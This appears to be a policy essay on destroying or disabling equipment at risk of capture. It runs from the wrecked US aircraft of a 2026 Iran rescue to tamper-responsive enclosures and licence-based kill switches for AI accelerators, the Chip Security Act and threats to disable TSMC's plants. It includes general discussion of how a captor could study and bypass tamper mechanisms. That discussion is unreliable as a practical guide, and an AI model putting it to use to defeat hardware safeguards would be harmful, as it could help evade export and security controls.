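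The helicopters picked up the officer, but the transports could not take off again. President Trump blamed wet sand at a press conference on 6 April (Senate Democrats, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2026). The Irish Times also reported that the nose gear of at least one transport had got stuck (*‘We got him’*, 2026). An American official quoted in a Reuters story instead described a mechanical failure (RTÉ, *How a perilous US rescue mission in Iran nearly went off course*, 2026).

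According to the Reuters story, the troops waited a couple of tense hours until lighter aircraft arrived. Trump said that three of these came in at 15-minute intervals, and that taking the equipment off the transports would have needed "another four hours". That would have roughly tripled their wait, with thousands of Iranians searching the region. According to Altman and Newdick (2026), in *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO*, American forces blew up the Little Birds because the lighter aircraft could not carry them.

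*Night Stalker AH-6 Little Bird Helicopters Destroyed At Forward Landing Site* (Rogoway, 2026) explains that such aircraft are full of sensitive sensors, communications and defensive systems. The airframes were much less secret, since other countries have flown ordinary versions of both types for years. Protecting only the electronics would have required less destruction, but the troops may not have had time to find every electronic unit.

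Early accounts disagreed about how many helicopters the Americans lost:

- Iran's military command, quoted by Fortune (2026), claimed two Black Hawks, a larger type.
- Photographs of the site appeared to show two burned-out Little Birds.
- Trump spoke of three helicopters, as does The Aviationist's *New Details Emerge About Rescue Mission Deep Inside Iran* (2026).
- Air Force Times (2026) gave a range of two to four.
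- The Reuters story gave four.

The best available figure is four helicopters, which the Congressional Research Service takes from a report to Congress that the Pentagon's inspector general published on 14 September. That report identifies them as AH-6s, the attack version of the Little Bird. An official investigation five months later is better evidence than a speech or a photograph that may not show the whole site. Trump may have been counting only the helicopters that the troops assembled and flew, but nobody has explained the difference publicly. With the two transports, the total was six aircraft.

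It is still uncertain how the transports were destroyed. *What we know about the commando raid* (Slayton, 2026), published on the day of the rescue, says the troops destroyed them, as does the Reuters story. The Associated Press' *During the rescue of the F-15 airman in Iran* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the military blew them up, which could mean either a demolition team or an air strike. In August, White listed them among disabled aircraft that American forces had bombed, but linked to Slayton's article, which does not mention bombs. *American airman rescue*, a Fox News opinion piece, says American fighters strafed them, but it gets the type of transport wrong.

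The troops probably demolished the aircraft themselves, because the two reports closest to the event agree that they did. An air strike may have followed, since the force could then have left before the strike hit anything that survived the demolition. The Congressional Research Service reports only that US forces destroyed the aircraft.

The force had clearly practised parts of the mission. Trump said the troops assembled three helicopters in less than ten minutes after unloading them, while the plan reported by CBS News allowed about fifteen. He also described the lighter aircraft as a contingency already waiting. No public account mentions a priority list for the transports or a rehearsal of their destruction.

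### What the wreckage shows

Photographs that Iran released on 5 April show recognisable wreckage, although Trump said that the Americans had blown the transports "to smithereens". Rogoway describes a burned-out C-130 hulk, two wrecked Little Birds, a helicopter's rotor mast and a large field of debris. William Goodhind, an imagery analyst quoted by Reuters in Dawn, judged one piece of wreckage consistent with an MC-130J or an HC-130J, the rescue version of the same aircraft. An expert could therefore recognise the family from a burned fragment but not the version. The versions differ partly in their special equipment, so the fire had at least removed the obvious signs of that equipment.

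In August, Iranian state media showed wreckage from the war in an underground chamber. Lendon and Yee, in *Iran displays wreckage of downed US and Israeli aircraft*, wrote that some of it appeared to be engines from an MC-130J. The Aviationist wrote that the display reportedly included parts of the transports, but that they were not immediately identifiable. If they are engines, Iran has gained little from them, because airliners have used a closely related model since the 1990s.

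Neither set of photographs shows whether any of the transports' electronics survived. Iran would have good reason to show the engines and conceal a computer that could still be read. The photographs can therefore prove that some parts survived, but not that the rest were destroyed.

Other objects in the display show that even a little wreckage can be informative. Markings on the F-15E identified the individual aircraft, number 00-3000. Propellers are too large to hide and too solid to burn away completely. One Reaper's had four blades instead of the usual three, and The Aviationist recognised the aircraft as the extended-range version, which can fly for up to 34 hours.

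The Pentagon still seems to be protecting something about the Little Bird that picked up the weapons officer. When it released film of the rescue in September, it blurred that helicopter but left the larger ones from the first rescue visible, according to *New DUDE 44 Rescue Footage Reveals More About Aircraft Used in Iran* (Demerly, 2026). If the blurring hides special equipment, the Pentagon may believe that the four burned wrecks did not reveal it. It may also blur that unit's helicopters out of habit.

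### Minutes are not enough

| Case | Time to destroy | Method | What the other side kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pueblo*, 1968 | About 1 hour | Crew, by hand | Ship, most documents, cipher machines |
| EP-3, 2001 | About 40 minutes | Crew, by hand | Aircraft for three months, some keys, papers and computers |
| Black Hawk, 2011 | Under 40 minutes | Hammer, then demolition | Tail for about three weeks |
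| RQ-170, 2011 | Days | None | Nearly the whole drone |
| MQ-9, 2025 | Not public | Removal, then demolition | Nothing publicly known |
| Six aircraft, 2026 | About 2 hours | Probably demolition by troops | Burned hulks, rotor parts, possibly engines |

The crew of the *Pueblo* had more time than the crew of the EP-3 but lost more material, because they had far more to destroy and much of it was paper. Carrying half as much paper would have helped as much as doubling the hour they had. There was plenty of time to destroy the RQ-170, but no permission. The Abbottabad team had the least time but left only the helicopter's tail, partly because it included people who knew how to destroy a helicopter and had brought what they needed.

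These six cases became public mostly because something went wrong, and successful destruction seldom makes the news, so they probably make emergency destruction look less reliable than it is. The survival of large parts is more likely to be a general pattern, since it follows from how blast and fire work. A prepared crew can destroy radios, computers and keys in minutes because they are small, but destroying a secret tail or wing takes explosives, access and some luck.

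Designers can also make the sensitive parts easier to remove. Trump's four-hour figure suggests that nobody had designed the transports' equipment for quick removal. If the most secret boxes could have come out in 20 minutes, the troops could have unbolted them during the two-hour wait and carried home as many as the lighter aircraft had room for. They would still have had a reason to burn the rest, but any pieces that survived would have mattered less.

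## AI data centres at risk of seizure

An AI data centre holds too much hardware for anyone to carry away, whereas the troops who burned their transports in Iran might have carried home a few boxes of electronics. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a site with 100,000 accelerators would have roughly 1,400 racks weighing about 1,900 tonnes in total. At $40,000 each, the accelerators alone would cost $4 billion.

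A data centre's secrets are easier to keep from a captor than its chips. Staff could erase the encryption keys for the stored model weights and clear the accelerators' memory, but a captor that could not buy such chips would still gain enough computing power to train its own large model.

### Takeover, invasion and theft

American companies are building large AI data centres in other countries, including a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. A host government could take over such a site by passing a law and sending in officials, much as Russia put the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg under state management in 2023. Local staff who wrecked the equipment might go to prison, and the owner might hope to recover the site or get compensation. The owner would therefore want a response it could undo, such as withholding the licences the accelerators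 need to keep running.

The owner has less reason to hold back from destroying the chips if an invading army is about to seize them. The staff may have days of warning, but power and network links could fail long before any soldiers arrive, so an order from headquarters might never get through. The army could run the site in place or take the racks away. Moving them would take about 95 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. Running them all at another site would take about 170 megawatts of power and a liquid-cooling plant large enough for that load, although the army could split them between smaller sites.

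RAND, an American research organisation, lists a military takeover as one way an attacker could get hold of model weights. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, AI data centres are likely targets for China and Russia and are not on track to withstand advanced attacks by states.

Smugglers can also divert whole shipments of accelerators. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, describes an alleged plot to send China 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, roughly the price of a server with eight accelerators, so the 600 "chips" may have been servers containing nearly 5,000 accelerators. The smuggler in such a case may be the legal buyer. A mechanism under the buyer's control would then be useless, because the American government, not the buyer, wants to keep the chips from China.

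### Technicians, coolant and repairs

Data centres run day and night, with civilian technicians working beside the racks. A self-destruct mechanism that burns or explodes would endanger the technicians every day to guard against a seizure that will probably never happen. A military drone, by contrast, may spend years in storage and face capture on a single flight.

Technicians work in these data centres because the hardware keeps failing. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, roughly half of them because of faults in the accelerators or their memory. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have such a fault about every eight weeks. Many faults clear after a restart, but some require a technician to open the rack, which an intrusion sensor is designed to detect.

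Liquid cooling adds more openings, because pipes must carry coolant to every accelerator, and a captor might push a probe in beside them. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping one loop of liquid entirely inside the enclosure and passing its heat to a second loop through an exchanger at the boundary. For air-cooled machines, they suggest blowing the air through metal foam. This leaves no straight path for a probe, and a radio sensor could check the foam's shape.

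### Chip, tray, rack or hall

Petrie and Aarne wrote their 2025 study of flexHEG, the sealed-accelerator scheme, for the British research agency ARIA. The scheme is mainly meant to let AI developers prove to regulators or rival countries how they use their chips. A seizure poses much the same technical problem, since in both cases someone who physically holds the chip wants to use it without permission.

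An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough for checking how developers have used their chips, if inspectors can visit. But a broken seal would not deter an invading army. Only a tamper response that permanently disables the chips would prevent the army from using them.

The enclosure could surround anything from one chip to an entire data centre. A chip-sized enclosure leaves very little surface to attack, and getting inside would probably take specialised equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits. But developing one takes years of work with the chip's manufacturer, and the chip has to encrypt all confidential data it sends out. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic between an Nvidia H100 and its neighbours would use about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting the traffic to its memory as well would use another 11 per cent,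 though dedicated circuits might reduce both figures.

A rack-sized enclosure is quicker to design because it can be built for a standard rack rather than a particular chip. Data can also move between the accelerators inside without encryption. However, the enclosure has more surface where an attacker could find a flaw, and an attacker who defeats it gets all 72 accelerators in an NVL72. Enclosing a single tray, which holds four accelerators, is a compromise between enclosing the whole rack and enclosing each chip.

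Larger enclosures are more likely to contain something that needs repair. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure after sealing it, and suggest including spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory cells. Spares are easier to use in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU systems, where the chips form a grid and the system has to route data around any that fail.

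The spares could be expensive. If 2 per cent of accelerators a year failed in a way that only replacement could fix, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about seven in five years on average, and about 97 per cent of racks would still have at least 60 working. An owner who wanted to be confident of having 60 would therefore have to buy 72, or 20 per cent more. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent would ordinarily be a significant burden on developers, and that 20 per cent might be tolerable only with high-level political support.

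The cheapest security boundary is the data centre building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system for existing hardware that relies on guards, access controls and inspections, and keeps all confidential data on site. This could work between countries that each want to keep an agreement. It offers little protection against seizure, because an army or a host government that controls the building is already inside the boundary.

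An owner worried about seizure needs an enclosure around the chip, tray or rack, because a smaller enclosure still works after the guards have gone. The owner could also put one enclosure inside another. Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger enclosure would make it harder for an attacker to position tools against a chip-sized one.

### False firing across 100,000 accelerators

Suppose that each enclosure has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false firing each year, and that a false firing ruins every accelerator inside. With one accelerator per enclosure, the owner of 100,000 accelerators should expect

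100,000 × 0.001 = 100 false firings a year,

which would ruin 100 accelerators. With 72 per enclosure, there are about 1,389 enclosures and the owner should expect

1,389 × 0.001 = 1.4 false firings a year,

which would also ruin about 100 accelerators. The table gives the same calculation for all four boundaries.

| Enclosure | Accelerators in each | False firings per year | Average accelerators lost per year | Cost of one false firing |
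|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 100 | 100 | $40,000 |
| Tray | 4 | 25 | 100 | $160,000 |
| Rack | 72 | 1.4 | 100 | $2.9 million |
| Hall | 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | $4 billion |

False firings would cost an average of $4 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of what the accelerators cost, whatever the size of the enclosures, but the annual loss varies more as the enclosures get larger. If each enclosure holds one chip, the owner would lose between 80 and 120 chips in about 95 per cent of years. If each holds a rack, there is a 25 per cent chance of no false firings in a given year and a 16 per cent chance of at least three, which would destroy 216 or more chips. An enclosure the size of a hall would probably never fire by mistake, but a single false firing would destroy every chip inside.

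A data centre can absorb small, frequent losses more easily. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of accelerators, a training run using all 100,000 would have about 47 a day, based on Meta's figures, so one more every three or four days would make little difference. Losing a whole rack would also stop the run, and the owner would need a spare rack ready or have to continue with fewer accelerators.

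The averages are equal only because every enclosure in the example has the same false-firing rate. A rack has more sensors and openings than a chip, so its rate would probably be higher, and repairs would raise it further. If technicians opened each rack twice a year and set off the response by mistake on one visit in 1,000, they would cause about 2.8 more false firings a year, and the average loss would triple to 300 accelerators.

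The calculation also treats false firings as independent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Their owners could repair them, but a similar error in software controlling a destructive tamper response could ruin all 100,000 accelerators within hours, whatever the size of the enclosures. This risk is a good argument for flexHEG's rule against remote triggering.

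### What the security standards omit

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026, is meant to protect AI models against operations that the most capable states run with budgets of up to $1 billion. Its tamper response "may include zeroization of sensitive data", but the draft does not cover destroying hardware or what staff should do if an army or government takes over the site.

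Its alarm rules are designed for small groups of intruders. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open and within 15 minutes if it is in approved containers. A response that fast could stop a burglar, but a few guards could not hold off an army, and the law might require them to let in the host country's police.

The omission may be temporary, since the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others to later versions. But emergency destruction also takes years to prepare if it depends on circuits inside the chip. The draft is also meant to keep critical assets both secret and available, and a mechanism that can ruin working accelerators makes them less available.

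The standard's network rules cut the protected network off from all outside networks, so an order to erase could not come over the internet. It would have to come through an encrypted link from another of the company's protected sites, or from someone in the building. Owners would therefore need to decide in advance who on site may give the order, and what happens if that person has already fled.

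RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites built only to run trained models, protected from state attackers by strict separation and data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. RAND's published summary does not mention emergency erasure or destruction, but a diode that only lets data out would block a remote order for either.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) goes a little further and calls for a module that seals an accelerator in an enclosure with intrusion detection and zeroization, built to resist the best-equipped states. Leading firms estimate that developing it would take 18 months to four years. Like the SL5 draft, the paper is mainly about keeping model weights secret. This is understandable, because stolen weights could ruin an AI company, while it might insure against the theft of accelerators. The company's government may care more about the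 computing power that an enemy would gain.

Even an owner with a working mechanism might hesitate to use it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, 100,000 idle accelerators cost $4.8 million a day. If a manager acts on a false rumour, erasing the keys might lose a day's work, but destroying the accelerators would lose $4 billion.

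### Location checks and kill switches

A location check shows where a chip is but does not stop it from working. Disabling a chip stops it, sometimes only until the owner renews a licence, while destroying it stops it for good. Politicians and companies have been arguing about all three since 2025, and have often treated proposals for location checks as proposals for a kill switch.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill introduced in May 2025, concerns the location of chips. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The report mentions a voice vote, but *Chip Security Act* (2025), on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, records 42 votes to none. In July the bill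 went into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill, despite opposition from the technology industry, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. Neither chamber had held its final vote as of 9 December, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

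The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism is meant to verify reliably whether a chip "has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). It could be as simple as periodic audits of the buyer's site, but Rehman objects that a buyer who knows the audit dates can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The strictest option would make each chip answer electronic pings that reveal its location, but neither audits nor pings would stop a diverted chip from running.

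The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is weak evidence of what Nvidia thinks, because its representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster wants the bill to pass. Tracking by timed replies, described earlier, is at least plausible.

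China had already objected to both tracking and disabling. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained such technology.

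Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied on the company's website a few days later that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages.

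The Clipper chip is a weaker precedent than Reber suggested. Its best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users evade the government's access rather than letting outsiders in. An equivalent flaw in an accelerator would let a smuggler get round the off-switch. Reber's more general argument is stronger. Whoever stole the power to send a shutdown order could stop hospitals, banks and armies from using their accelerators, and the damage would be worse if the order destroyed the chips instead of pausing them.

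Reber also distinguished kill switches from features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because those are optional and the user controls them. An off-switch controlled by a data centre's owner would be more like the phone feature, so Nvidia's objection does not rule out using one to protect a site from an invading army. The objection would still exclude a switch that the US government could use against a buyer who smuggles chips, since the buyer would leave an optional feature off.

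O'Gara and colleagues discuss licensing as a way for governments to enforce rules on AI, and warn that it would need tamper protection strong enough to resist states. A buyer would also need to trust whoever issues the licences. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the flexHEG processor so that outsiders can look for backdoors, and requiring several parties to approve any update. They also suggest using processors from several manufacturers and comparing their results, but concede that a single compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the accelerator.

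Location checks require less trust because a mistake does not stop the accelerator. They are useful against theft, since a stolen accelerator either reports an unexpected location or stops responding, but they are nearly useless if a host government takes over a data centre, because every accelerator will correctly report that it has not moved.

### Making Taiwan's chip plants worthless to an invader

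Some strategists would threaten destruction to deter an invasion. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan should threaten to respond to a Chinese invasion by destroying the plants of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

McKinney and Harris argued that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so China's leaders had to believe that a successful invasion would leave them worse off. Only 6 per cent of the chips China used in 2020 were made domestically, so losing TSMC would cripple its high-tech industries during a war. The United States would help evacuate TSMC's engineers, whose knowledge an invader would also want. As a precedent, they cited Sweden, which similarly threatened to destroy its iron-ore mines to deter Nazi Germany.

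A self-destruct mechanism in a drone can work even if the enemy has never heard of it, but a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it. China might reasonably doubt that Taiwan's leaders would wreck their own economy once an invasion had begun. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest an automatic mechanism that would be triggered once an invasion was confirmed.

An automatic mechanism is more credible because it does not depend on a person who might lose their nerve, but this also means nobody can correct its errors. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, has said that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. If the mechanism had the same 0.1 per cent annual chance of a false firing as the enclosures above, false firings would cost an average of $2 billion a year. A false firing during a crisis might also convince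 China that the war had started.

Critics have also argued that the threat would not change China's mind, because China wanted Taiwan long before Taiwan made chips. McKinney (2024) replies in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that China has so far held back because the costs outweighed the benefits, and that the plants are among the things it weighs. He cites Chen Wenling, a prominent Chinese economist who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC.

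Suppose, using invented figures, that China's leaders value the plants at $500 billion and come to believe there is an 80 per cent chance that Taiwan would destroy them. The threat then reduces their expected gain from an invasion by $400 billion. It prevents the invasion only if they had expected a net gain of less than that, and it makes no difference if they would take Taiwan whatever the losses. McKinney himself accepts that the effect is marginal and hard to measure.

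The threat could also weaken Taiwan's defence. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that Taiwan's forces would need advanced chips to make missiles during a war, and recommends an embargo on chip sales to China instead. The objection is strongest against a mechanism that fires as soon as an invasion begins. Waiting until Chinese troops approach the plants would keep production going longer, but bombing or sabotage might have disabled the mechanism by then. An embargo avoids both problems but would not stop China from using captured plants.

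### Taiwan's objections and the remote switch

Taiwan's security chief said in October 2022 that there was no need to blow up TSMC, because its plants could not keep working without foreign supplies. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* quotes the same argument, that without the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines and other key components, "there is no way TSMC can continue its production". Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) type, which prints the finest circuits.

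McKinney doubts that the lack of supplies would stop China permanently. Chinese engineers have surprised many observers by how much they can do with an older generation of ASML machines, and they would have years to find substitutes. Captured AI accelerators depend much less on outside help than a chip plant does. If 5 per cent of them failed each year and the captor had no spare parts, 77 per cent would still be working after five years.

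Taiwan's defence minister said in May 2023 that Taiwan would not let the United States "blow up TSMC". McKinney attributes much of the Taiwanese reaction to a Chinese disinformation campaign, which presented his proposal as an American plot and left out that it applied only after an invasion. But even a government that understood the proposal could object to an ally destroying its most important industry. Elbridge Colby, whom President Trump later nominated to run Pentagon policy, gave Taiwan more reason for concern. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Colby supported destroying the plants and said the job shouldn't be left to Taiwan. McKinney and Harris had instead proposed that Taiwan's leaders make the threat and the United States support them.

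Disabling the machines might achieve much of the same effect without explosives. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan (republished in South China Morning Post as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). The copy in TechCentral (2024) adds that ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. The sources were anonymous, and these accounts do not show whether the machines could be restarted, so the term "self-destruct" in the Tom's Hardware headline overstates the evidence.

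McKinney welcomed the switch because it could disable many machines at almost the same time, and because ASML's and the Dutch government's involvement makes the threat more credible. China may also find it easier to believe that a Dutch company would switch off Taiwan's machines than that Taiwan would blow them up. However, the reports concern only the most advanced machines, so an invader might still capture older ones, which also make useful chips.

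The order also has to reach Taiwan. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect the island to the internet, and Chinese ships have cut the two that serve Matsu, a group of Taiwanese islands close to the Chinese coast. McKinney fears that China would cut the rest before an invasion, and considers Taiwan's satellite links inadequate as a backup. ASML could avoid having to send an order by making each machine stop unless it regularly received permission to continue. But China could then shut down Taiwan's most advanced production in peacetime just by cutting cables.

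American export controls may gradually weaken the threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants. McKinney argues that the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy in peacetime, the less it would lose if the plants were destroyed. If China fails to develop substitutes, however, the controls make the plants more tempting to capture. They also make AI accelerators in data centres abroad more tempting to seize, because the chips are worth more to a government that cannot buy its own.

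A host government might seize a data centre for $4 billion of accelerators if it expected no resistance, although nobody is likely to start a war over that amount. If the government knew that the accelerators would stop working within days without a licence from abroad, it would expect to gain little more than a building and a power connection. The owner could make this threat without endangering anyone or destroying anything, and could restore the accelerators if the dispute ended. But the owner would have to tell the host government about the licence before building the site, and the government might then prefer a supplier whose chips didn't need one.

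## Choosing between the chip and the whole machine

An owner who can stop a data centre's accelerators by withholding a licence gains little by also blowing up the building. Destroying the whole machine can make more sense for a stealth drone, because its shape and skin may be secret and nothing done to its chips will hide them. The table compares four methods by what each denies a captor.

| Method | Information | Design | Use | What it leaves |
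|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key erasure | Denied if all the data was encrypted | Not denied, except for designs loaded as data | Denied only if the device needs the key to start | A working machine with a readable circuit layout |
| Electrical disabling | Denied only if the damage reaches the keys or memory | Not denied | Denied | A dead chip with its layout almost intact, and any storage elsewhere |
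| Physical destruction of the chip | Denied for data in that chip | Denied for that chip if the pieces are small enough | Denied | The other chips, drives, sensors and airframe |
| Broad destruction | Usually denied, but a memory chip may survive | Partly denied | Denied | Large or heat-resistant parts |

The effect of electrical disabling depends on which circuits it reaches. The Vermont-Marvell circuit destroys only a key, which suits the anti-counterfeiting use described in TechRadar's *Self-destruct chips could help combat a criminal plague that costs businesses billions*. The off-switch Petrie designed for stolen and diverted chips blocks their calculations.

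Some secrets in a chip's design are much easier to extract than others. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (Vijayakumar, Patil and colleagues, 2019) ranks what a captor might learn. The easiest to learn is the manufacturing process, such as how closely the factory can space its wires, and the paper cites a $16,000 commercial analysis of one Intel process. The hardest is a complete layout from which another factory could make an identical chip. A die broken into large pieces would still reveal the process, and perhaps the layout.

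Vijayakumar and colleagues consider physical tamper protection infeasible in most applications and recommend disguising the circuit instead. A designer can change the doping, the trace impurities that control a transistor's behaviour, so that two circuits look the same under an ordinary microscope but work differently. Because this disguise has no trigger, it cannot fail to fire or go off by accident. But it does not stop a captor from using the chip, and some laboratory techniques can detect doping.

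Even the owner may not know which parts need protection. GAO's *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004), a study by Congress's auditors, describes a programme manager who listed 400 critical technologies in one weapon system before an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager treated an entire system as one critical technology, and the agency identified about 15 within it.

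### One survivor in twenty

Suppose an enemy captures 20 identical radios, each with a self-destruct mechanism that works 95 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one radio survives is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 64 per cent.

If an enemy captures 20 radios and the self-destruct mechanism works 95 per cent of the time, one radio will survive on average. The enemy will probably get the design, since that takes only one intact radio, but will be unable to use the other 95 per cent. AI accelerators captured for their computing power are like radios captured for use, because the mechanism still denies the enemy most of them.

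| Units captured | Chance that at least one survives | Average number still working |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

If 20 devices were captured, each one's mechanism would have to work 99.74 per cent of the time to keep the overall chance of losing the design at 5 per cent. Engineers would need about 1,170 successful tests in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 59 to show that a mechanism works 95 per cent of the time.

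For stored information, the damage from one radio that escapes destruction depends on whether the radios share a key. If they do, that radio can expose the whole network until the owner changes the key.

Losing 30 units is realistic. GAO mentions a weapon programme that lost an estimated 30 systems during military operations, though an enemy may not have obtained all of them. The programme's manager thought it needed no protection because none of its critical technologies was classified, even though the Pentagon had reported that the technology was a target for reverse engineering.

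The owner also has to consider other equipment that contains the same secret. GAO describes a critical technology that two armed services used but only one had protected. An intelligence official suggested that an enemy could have learned about both systems from the unprotected one. Both services eventually protected the technology.

The 64 per cent figure assumes that failures are independent, but a bad batch of batteries could disable every mechanism at once. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of such a shared flaw, the chance of losing the design rises only slightly, from 64 to 66 per cent. The average number of working radios nearly doubles, from 1 to 1.95, because the shared flaw would leave all 20 working.

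If a shared flaw were the only possible cause of failure, the mechanisms would all work 95 per cent of the time and all fail the other 5 per cent, so the chance of losing the design would be only 5 per cent. The enemy would still get one working radio on average, but would have a 1-in-20 chance of getting all 20 and would otherwise get none. Shared flaws are therefore a greater worry for an owner protecting computing power than for one protecting a design.

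An enemy can assemble working equipment from partly destroyed units. If soldiers smash the power supply in ten of twenty radios and the receiver in the other ten, the enemy can build ten working radios from the remains. To prevent this, *TM 11-6625-524-14-4*, a US Army equipment manual, instructs soldiers to destroy the same important parts in every unit. If they don't have time to finish, they should destroy some units adequately instead of damaging all of them partially. That makes sense when the goal is to keep the enemy from using the equipment, but if the design is secret, an untouched unit would reveal it. Soldiers would then do better to destroy the most revealing part of every unit.

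### An enemy with units to spare

An enemy who captures many units can sacrifice some to learn how the mechanism works, then disarm the rest. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of experts to this task and develop a method that works across its whole stock of accelerators. How practical the method is would depend on its success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost per chip.

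Suppose a captor has 10,000 accelerators worth $40,000 each and ruins 500 in experiments to find a method that saves half of the rest. If the laboratory work costs $1,000 for each chip treated, the captor spends $9.5 million and ends up with 4,750 working accelerators worth $190 million. A captor with 20 accelerators has too few for such experiments, so the objection is much stronger for a data centre than for a few crashed drones.

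A captor who wants a design needs to open only one unit intact. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, even if the captor learns nothing from the failures.

One reply is that the captor may run out of time. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an attack has less to gain because AI accelerators last about three years, and their owners may upgrade every two. If the captor needs a year to find a method and another to apply it, most of its stock may be outdated by the time it finishes. But a country that cannot buy newer chips would probably keep running the old ones.

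American policy accepts that tamper protection may eventually fail. DoD's *What Is Anti Tamper* states that the purpose of such protection is to "prevent and/or delay exploitation". A two-year delay would be much more valuable for an AI accelerator than for an airframe that will fly for 30 years.

An owner can also choose a mechanism that still works when a captor understands it. A captor who studies an off-switch does not get the secret key that signs its licences, but might find a way to bypass the switch. Varying the mechanism between batches would make what a captor learns from one batch less useful against the others, but engineers would have to test every version.

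Petrie and Aarne argue that protection is good enough if getting round it is not worthwhile for most attackers. They compare this with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made cheating less worthwhile without perfect verification. The comparison is discouraging because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

### When a mechanism is worth fitting

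A mechanism is worth fitting if

chance of capture × loss avoided > fitting and weight + upkeep + false firing + harm to people.

The loss avoided is the damage a capture would do, multiplied by the share the mechanism would prevent. All figures have to cover the same period, such as a year.

Pentagon policy follows similar reasoning. A directive, DoD (2015), calls for "cost-effective, risk-based protections". DAU's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, combines three factors: the consequence of losing a technology, its exposure to capture or export, and the threat, meaning an adversary's interest and skill in obtaining it. The threat affects how much loss a protection prevents, because a captor who cannot read a die learns little from it.

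The cost of fitting protection can be much higher than the price of the parts. GAO found that tamper protection added about 10 per cent to unit costs in one programme and about 10 per cent to the budget of another. A third programme approved $12.5 million of protection work after its contractor had proposed $35 million, and the work contributed to a six-month delay. The contractor expected protection to add $3,372 to the price of each later unit.

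Protection can also damage the equipment. In one programme GAO examined, a protective coating made the system malfunction, and a national laboratory melted key components while trying to fix the problem. The contractor eventually developed protection that worked. These cases are more than 20 years old, but a designer who adds a tamper response to a hot, densely packed accelerator could face similar problems.

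### A drone, an aircraft and a rack

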